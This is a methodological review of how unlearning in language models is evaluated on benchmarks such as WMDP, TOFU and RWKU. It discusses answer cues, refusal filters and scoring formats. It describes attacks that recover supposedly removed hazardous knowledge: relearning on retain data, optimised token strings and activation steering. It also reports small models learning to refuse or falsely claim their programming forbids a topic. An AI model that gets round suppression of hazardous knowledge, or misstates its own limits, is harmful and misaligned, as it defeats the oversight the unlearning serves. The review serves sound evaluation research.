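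The smaller models learned to refuse without being rewarded for refusing. With the word-list reward, the 0.5-billion-parameter model had a median refusal or avoidance rate of 98%, since refusing is a simple way to avoid forbidden words. Even with the anti-refusal reward, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a rate of 100% when training started from the original version. When asked how the Industrial Revolution influenced Marx, that model apologised and explained at length that its programming kept it from discussing political topics. The classifier wrongly counted this as an answer. It also wrongly counted "This method is transformative" as a refusal when a 7-billion-parameter model trained to refuse gave that reply to a question about Marlon Brando's acting.

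The held-out questions may also contain a cue. They come from the same pool as the training questions, and the published examples are long questions that name the person. After training with the refusal reward, the 1.5-billion-parameter model refused or avoided all the held-out questions at the median and revealed nothing, yet its RWKU forget score fell by only 0.024. The rubric reward lowered that score by 0.163 from the same starting point, so it could have fallen further. The model had probably learned to refuse questions like those it trained on while still answering many of RWKU's, which include gap-filling and adversarial prompts. Balbastre and colleagues don't test this directly. Asking the same model similar long questions about other people would show whether the person's name or the style of the question triggers the refusal.

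### Controls a tester can run

Removing the template is the easiest control, and the ECO experiment shows that it can overturn a result. A stricter version, only proposed here, would swap the templates, so that hazardous questions appear under the heading "college biology" and harmless ones under a WMDP heading. A method that follows the heading would fail on both sets.

Kim and colleagues have already tested indirect questions, which refer to the target without naming it. These questions raised RMU's leak rate but lowered the retrained model's. They would also be a natural test for the keyword filter.

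Researchers have also tried putting forget keywords into retain prompts, as in the MMLU questions with a forgotten term among the wrong answers. Hu and colleagues made this control easier to repeat by compiling a list of terms for each benchmark, which for RWKU is the names of the 200 people. Testers can also use the lists to replace several wrong answers at once. The control detects only methods that overreact to a word, so it would miss a filter that checks for both a name and a question about that person.

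Thaker and colleagues recommend hidden formats, but none of the five main benchmarks keeps a format secret. Many studies have tested models with new formats after unlearning, and Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) reports another case in which results from changed questions and strategic prompts contradicted those from the standard tests. However, developers can prepare for any format once a paper has published it.

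The last control measures the prompts themselves. A tester trains a simple classifier on half of the forget and retain prompts and checks how well it sorts the other half. Suppose it flags a share $t$ of the forget prompts and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the retain prompts. If the original model's accuracy on the two sets is $a_F$ and $a_R$, and a flagged prompt earns nothing, a filter built from this classifier would score

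$$(1-t)\,a_F \ \text{ on forget prompts and } \ (1-f)\,a_R \ \text{ on retain prompts}$$

If, for example, $t$ is 95%, $f$ is 2% and both accuracies are 90%, the filter scores 4.5% on the forget set and 88.2% on the retain set without removing any knowledge. An unlearning method with similar scores may have removed knowledge, but the scores aren't evidence that it did. Thaker and colleagues' WMDP classifier is similar to this control, though they presented it as a possible defence. Benchmark designers could publish the filter's scores next to those of the unlearning methods, which doesn't yet seem to be standard practice.

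Easy separation isn't always a fault. Questions about Harry Potter should look different from questions about astronomy, and a filter that can tell them apart in a test may also do so in use. To find out what the classifier relies on, the tester can blank out names and topic words and retrain it. If it still separates the sets, it is using their layout. For TOFU, the tester should also keep all the questions about each author together, in either the training half or the test half. The same procedure produced the forget and retain authors, so a classifier that has never seen the names in the test half should do little better than chance.

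### When a filter is a legitimate safeguard

Someone who runs a chatbot could object that users never access the weights, so it makes no difference to them whether the model has lost the knowledge or a filter withholds it. Thaker and colleagues largely agree, and consider filters reasonable where users reach the model only through an interface and nobody requires the weights to match a retrained model's. They add that filters may work better in practice than methods based on further training.

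Filters are also quick to deploy. Liu and colleagues applied ECO to 100 models of up to 236 billion parameters, with no added overhead for the larger ones. They argue that speed matters because a risk continues until unlearning is finished. They assume that users can send prompts and see outputs but can't see the weights, so they aim for what they call weak unlearning, in which the outputs resemble a retrained model's. A retrained model would be very unlikely to give a stock refusal, so ECO corrupts the prompt instead.

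A filter with a fixed refusal can therefore support a suppression claim about the product as a whole. ECO's corrupted prompts could also support the claim that the product's outputs resemble those of a retrained model, if a comparison on realistic prompts confirms this. Neither kind of filter supports a claim that the data's influence has been removed from the weights, and anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without the filter. Thaker and colleagues, too, would reserve the word "unlearning" for deletion and call the rest "censorship" or "alignment".

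Even the suppression claim holds only if the filter catches users' prompts as reliably as it catches the test prompts. The tester also has to count the harmless prompts that the filter blocks. For example, a filter that blocks every prompt containing "Michael Jordan" to stop questions about the basketball player would also block questions about the computer scientist of the same name.

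## Test prompts that give away the answer

Some cues give the model the answer instead of triggering a refusal, which makes unlearning look less effective than it is. These cues can come from the answer options, from text the tester adds to the prompt, or from extra training the tester gives the model before asking the questions.

Multiple choice is the simplest case. Suppose each question has four options, and a model can solve a share $g$ of the questions from the options alone. If it has no target knowledge and guesses on the rest, its expected score is

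$$g + \frac{1-g}{4}$$

With $g$ at 30%, the model scores 47.5%. If the original model scored 65%, a tester who expected 25% from a model without the targeted knowledge would conclude that unlearning had removed less than half of that knowledge, when it had removed all of it.

The cues inflate the original model's score too. It can reach 65% even if it has learned the answers to only a third of the questions without cues. A developer who keeps adjusting the unlearning method until the score falls to 25% would also have to stop the model from using the cues, which would make it worse at multiple choice than a model that never learned the subject.

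### Options that stand out in WMDP

The answer options in WMDP's biology questions can give away the answer. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest option gives 46% accuracy. It also tested models on the options without the question. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.67%, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. Llama 3.3 is unlikely to have memorised the benchmark, because its training data reportedly end in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out.

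All three models chose the right option for 405 of the 1,273 questions (31.8%). If they had guessed independently at random, all three would have been right on about 20. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 and called the remaining 868 WMDP-Bio Robust. The overall scores imply that the three models still got 27–34% of those 868 right without seeing the question, so a few cues may remain.

O'Brien and colleagues mainly wanted to see whether removing dangerous biology from the training text keeps a model from learning it. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on unfiltered text and others on filtered text. The strong filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a list of about 6,000. The weak filter did the same for most of training, but in the final stage it used a classifier to let harmless documents back in. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology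 questions.

| Training text | All questions | Shortcut questions (405) | Robust questions (868) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Strong filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |

(The strong filter's figures don't quite agree, since the two groups of questions imply 39.3% overall.)

Models with little exposure to the subject still score about 40% on the full benchmark and 34% on the robust questions. These scores are more realistic targets than 25% for a method that claims to remove this material.

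O'Brien and colleagues say the gap between the shortcut and robust questions confirms that the benchmark contains exploitable patterns. Difficulty probably explains part of the gap, because questions that three models can answer from the options alone are likely to be easy. Filtering lowered accuracy by 17–24 points on the shortcut questions but by only about 9 on the robust ones. If models relied only on the options for the shortcut questions, filtering would have made little difference. Many of these questions therefore test knowledge as well, and removing them makes the benchmark worse at distinguishing a model that knows the subject from one that doesn't.

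The cybersecurity part of WMDP may have similar cues. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined which answers an unlearned model recovered when an attacker trained it further. The correct option was the longest in 11 of the 21 questions where accuracy rose, but in only one of the other seven. With so few questions, chance could explain the difference. One question, however, does give away its answer. It asks what a setting called "max_len" does in a software-testing tool, and the correct answer is that it sets the maximum length of a test input.

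### Answering without the question

A model that picks the right option without seeing the question hasn't necessarily used a trick. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models only the answer choices from three general benchmarks. All of them beat random guessing, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on grade-school science. The researchers then read 180 of the written explanations for science questions to see how the models chose.

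Some explanations relied on shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, they used facts about the options, ruled out false statements or inferred the missing question. When a model tried to reconstruct the question, its version matched the real one 83% of the time if it then answered correctly and 9% of the time if it answered wrongly. Balepur and colleagues conclude that choices-only accuracy isn't enough to show that a benchmark is flawed. They accept that written explanations may not reflect how a model chose its answer, and that some models may have seen the questions in training.

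This matters for unlearning because a model that reconstructs the question and answers it from memory has learned the fact. The three models that O'Brien and colleagues used to find shortcuts were not filtered to remove dangerous biology, so they may have solved some of the 405 questions that way. A better test would give only the options to one of the filtered models. If a model that never learned the subject can still pick the right answer, the options reveal it.

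*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) separates the two cases in another way. It reports a shortcut only if models pick the right option without seeing the question and also guess the question incorrectly. The best language-model judge agreed with human labels on 82% of items. This rule would probably return some of the 405 questions to the robust set.

### What the retain set teaches about the forget set

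Relearning tests can also give away answers, because the extra training often uses retain data. If the model then scores much higher on the forget questions, evaluators usually conclude that it had the knowledge all along. That conclusion assumes the extra training taught the model nothing about the forget set.

Feng and colleagues tested this assumption on TOFU in the Phi-1.5 experiment mentioned earlier. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each invented author, and trained the model on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU, so its original training could not have covered any of these authors. Its accuracy still rose significantly on the remaining questions, which Feng and colleagues present as questions about other people. A model can therefore appear to have retained facts that it was never trained on.

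If question writers share patterns, as Feng and colleagues argue, Phi-1.5 could have learned what a typical answer looks like. But it is a small model, and it may also have been learning how to answer multiple-choice questions. Training it on multiple-choice questions about an unrelated subject would show how much of the rise came from practice with the format. O'Brien and colleagues tried something similar with nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, and their models gained only about two points on WMDP-Bio Robust, with or without filtering. Those models had already seen many such questions, so Phi-1.5 might have gained more from the practice.

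This objection does not apply to every relearning result. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which RMU had reduced accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to 29.9%. Training on five examples from the retain set raised it to 62.4%, close to the original 64.4%. Five such examples could hardly teach the answers to more than a thousand questions. Cues in the options also seem insufficient to explain the recovery, since much larger models scored only 50–55% from the options alone. Most of the recovered score probably reflects knowledge that RMU had suppressed.

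Where a retrained model exists, an evaluator can give it the same extra training as the unlearned model. *UNO* (2025) did this with image generators, using 20 examples and 50 training steps. On handwritten digits, every unlearned model produced less of the forgotten class than the retrained model did, so the test gave no sign of residual knowledge. On celebrity faces, every unlearned model recovered more than the retrained one. Each result comes from a single run, but the comparison shows that the extra training alone does not explain the recovery on faces.

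### Scoring the letter or the text

Even with the same question and the same model, a multiple-choice score depends on how the evaluator reads off the answer. Letter scoring shows the model the question with all four options and takes whichever letter it considers most probable:

$$\arg\max_{\ell \in \{A,B,C,D\}} P(\ell \mid \text{question and options})$$

Text scoring leaves the options out of the prompt. The evaluator measures how probable the model finds each answer $a_i$ after the question, corrects for length and takes the highest:

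$$\arg\max_{i} \frac{1}{|a_i|}\log P(a_i \mid \text{question})$$

Under text scoring, the model can't compare the options, so it can't look for the odd one out. O'Brien and colleagues used this method on 1,076 of the WMDP biology questions, leaving out those that make no sense without the options, such as ones with the answer "Both A and C". The filtered models scored about 25%, compared with 34–35% when they answered the robust questions by letter. Their advantage over guessing had probably come from comparing the options.

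Text scoring can also underestimate knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.4% by letter on the full set but 46.3% by text. The model's knowledge of biology was presumably the same in both tests, but a model can assign a low probability to a correct answer with unusual wording. A low text score is therefore weaker evidence of forgetting than it seems.

In relearning tests, Feng and colleagues found that further training restored unlearned models to roughly their original accuracy when scored on answer letters, but the recovery was much weaker when scored on answer text, especially after NPO. An evaluator who used only one of these scores could therefore report either that the knowledge had returned or that most of it was gone, depending on which one they chose.

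A test with only four answers also can't show how often a model would choose to say it doesn't know. Reisizadeh and colleagues added "Sorry, I don't know the answer" as a fifth option to WMDP's biology questions. Scoring by the text of the options, they found that the original model chose it 12.4% of the time, the RMU model 62.5% and the NPO model 94.2%. But choosing the fifth option doesn't show that a model lacks the knowledge. NPO may have made biological answers so improbable that the apology ranks above them.

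### A prompt with room for the answers

Some evaluators search for text that elicits an unlearned model's remaining knowledge. A program tries many token strings, keeps those that improve the model's answers to a few questions, and produces a single string to put before every question. The string usually looks like nonsense to a person. If accuracy rises, the evaluator may conclude that the string has recovered suppressed knowledge.

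Feng and colleagues report that one such string produced 53.9% accuracy on WMDP's biology questions when they scored letters, but 26.3% when they checked the model's open answers. The drop is hard to interpret because the paper describes the second test both as open-ended generation and as a "maximum text" task. A score of 26.3% would be a substantial leak if the model had to write each answer unaided, since guesses would almost never be right, but it would be about chance if the model ranked four answer texts. In either case, the letter score overstates how often the string gets the model to state the answer.

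Feng and colleagues also asked whether the string could contain the answers itself. A choice among four options takes two bits to record. For about 1,300 questions at 55% accuracy, they estimate that the answers need

$$1300 \times 2 \times 0.55 \approx 1430 \text{ bits}$$

The string has 100 tokens, each from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so it can carry

$$100 \times \log_2 32000 \approx 1500 \text{ bits}$$

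The estimate overstates how much information the answers need, because a model that guesses is already right a quarter of the time. The information-theoretic minimum for raising accuracy from 25% to 55% is about 0.29 bits per question, or 380 bits in total, which is less than the capacity available.

The string has room for the answers but may not contain them. Łucki and colleagues used fewer than ten questions to search for it, so the search had no direct access to the answers to the others. So in a further experiment, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the WMDP biology test until it had memorised the answers, then used seven questions to find a string that worked on this model. When they put that string in front of the questions for the original model, which had not had the extra training, the original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

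Feng and colleagues conclude that a prompt can inject knowledge about the forget set. The experiment shows that a string can raise a model's score without reversing any unlearning, but the string may have done this without injecting knowledge. It may have helped the original Llama use some biology it had learned in its normal training, or made it better at spotting the option that stands out. The final score of 53.8% is within the range that larger models reached from the options alone.

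Results from *Deep Ignorance* fit the second explanation. O'Brien and colleagues attacked the filtered models by changing their internal activations to make them produce correct answers. This worked surprisingly well for multiple choice, but not when they scored the text of each answer without showing the options. They suspect the attack taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests. Whether an attack teaches a model answers or tricks, the higher score isn't evidence that the model had kept the target knowledge.

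Feng and colleagues draw two principles from these experiments. The first, minimal information injection, is that an evaluation should add as little new information to the model as possible. The second, downstream task awareness, is their advice mentioned earlier to test a model in the ways people will use it.

To apply the first principle, they recommend that evaluators set and publish an "injection budget", a limit on how much information an attack may add. Nobody has a good way to measure this yet. Counting bits gives only an upper limit, and by that measure an ordinary paragraph about gardening carries more information than the 100-token string. The relevant quantity is how much the added text reveals about the answers, which an evaluator could estimate by using the same text on a model that never learned those answers.

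Feng and colleagues also recommend memorisation tests, which search for a short prompt that makes the model reproduce a much longer text. The prompt is too short to contain that text, so a positive result is strong evidence that the information is in the model. A negative result is inconclusive, because a model can contain a fact without having memorised a sentence about it.

### Equal scores and different answers

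Two models can have the same multiple-choice score but behave very differently when they write their own answers. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* compared 12 unlearning methods on WMDP, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The researchers used a second model to judge whether each written response implied the correct answer. The table compares NPO and RMU.

| Method | WMDP, multiple choice | WMDP, written answer implies the correct one | MMLU |
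|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 28% | 2% | 46% |
| RMU | 27% | 16% | 60% |

The two methods seem to have removed the same amount of knowledge when measured by multiple choice, but RMU left much more behind when measured by written answers. The original model's written answers implied the correct answer 70% of the time. A larger judge and GPT-4o-mini gave RMU similar scores, 17% and 12%, so the choice of judge doesn't explain the difference.

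One question asks about a potential risk of obtaining virus particles when synthesising viral genomes. The correct option is B, "Re-creating dangerous pathogens", but both unlearned models chose D. When asked to write an answer, the NPO model repeated "@nate" and the RMU model produced a vague, ungrammatical sentence. NPO had pushed the scores for all four letters down to similar low values, while RMU had mostly changed their order. NPO's 2% therefore partly reflects damage to the model's ability to write, which fits its lower MMLU score.

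RMU's 16% isn't clear evidence of residual knowledge either. In the example, the original model's written answer begins with the letter B, so the prompt apparently still included the options. A model that copied an option at random would be right about a quarter of the time. The answer to the example question is also easy to guess, because the question asks for a risk and only one option names an obvious danger.

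Models trained with other methods gave written answers that implied the correct one more often, 24% of the time for DPO and 38% for ELM, which trains a model to answer as a novice in the subject would. These scores would be easier to interpret next to those of a model that had never learned the material.

### Baselines, reference models and answer formats

The simplest control is to run every multiple-choice test again without the questions. Suppose the original model scores 65% with the questions and 50% without them, while the unlearned model scores 48% and 46%. The questions add 15 points for the original model but only two for the unlearned one, so most of the unlearned model's 48% comes from the options. This gain can underestimate what a model knows, because the model may use its knowledge to reconstruct the missing question. A low score without the questions can also mean that unlearning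 has disrupted the model's response to any technical term.

Changing the marking scheme helps less. In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) suggest borrowing methods from school exams, such as taking off marks for wrong answers. If a wrong answer on a four-option question loses a third of a mark, random guessing scores zero on average. But a model that can solve 30% of the questions from cues in the options would still score 30%.

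A model that never saw the data gives a better baseline, because it can use the same cues and general knowledge as the unlearned model. WMDP doesn't include a retrained model, but O'Brien and colleagues released models trained on filtered and unfiltered data. A researcher can apply unlearning to an unfiltered model and compare it with a filtered one of the same size and design. Yoon and colleagues would accept the best available approximation where an exact retrained model doesn't exist.

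The approximation is imperfect because a filter can miss relevant documents or remove harmless ones that would have helped the model answer, and it may not remove the same material as the forget set. *SHRED* (2026) searched WMDP's forget documents for a longer keyword from each correct answer and found one for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. Many of the matches were coincidental. A model retrained without those documents could therefore still answer many of the questions from what it learned elsewhere. Results from the filtered biology models don't establish how many cybersecurity questions it could answer.

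Testing several answer formats shows whether a result depends on the options offered, and even reordering the options can help. Khan and colleagues found that unlearned vision-language models recovered 25% of apparently forgotten science answers when the options were reordered, compared with 6% for the retrained model. Tests in which the model writes its own answer matter more for predicting leaks in use, because people seldom give a chatbot a list of options. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber estimate that, in one collection of ChatGPT conversations, users ask the model to evaluate or compare something in only about 7% of requests.

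The formats and the reference model are most useful together. O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking, which changes a model's internal activations on harmful text, to the unfiltered model. Its score on multiple-choice questions was then slightly lower than that of the filtered models, which had never learned the subject. Its score was slightly higher than theirs when the researchers scored the text of each answer without showing the options. Relative to the filtered models, circuit breaking had therefore suppressed too much in the first format and too little in the second.
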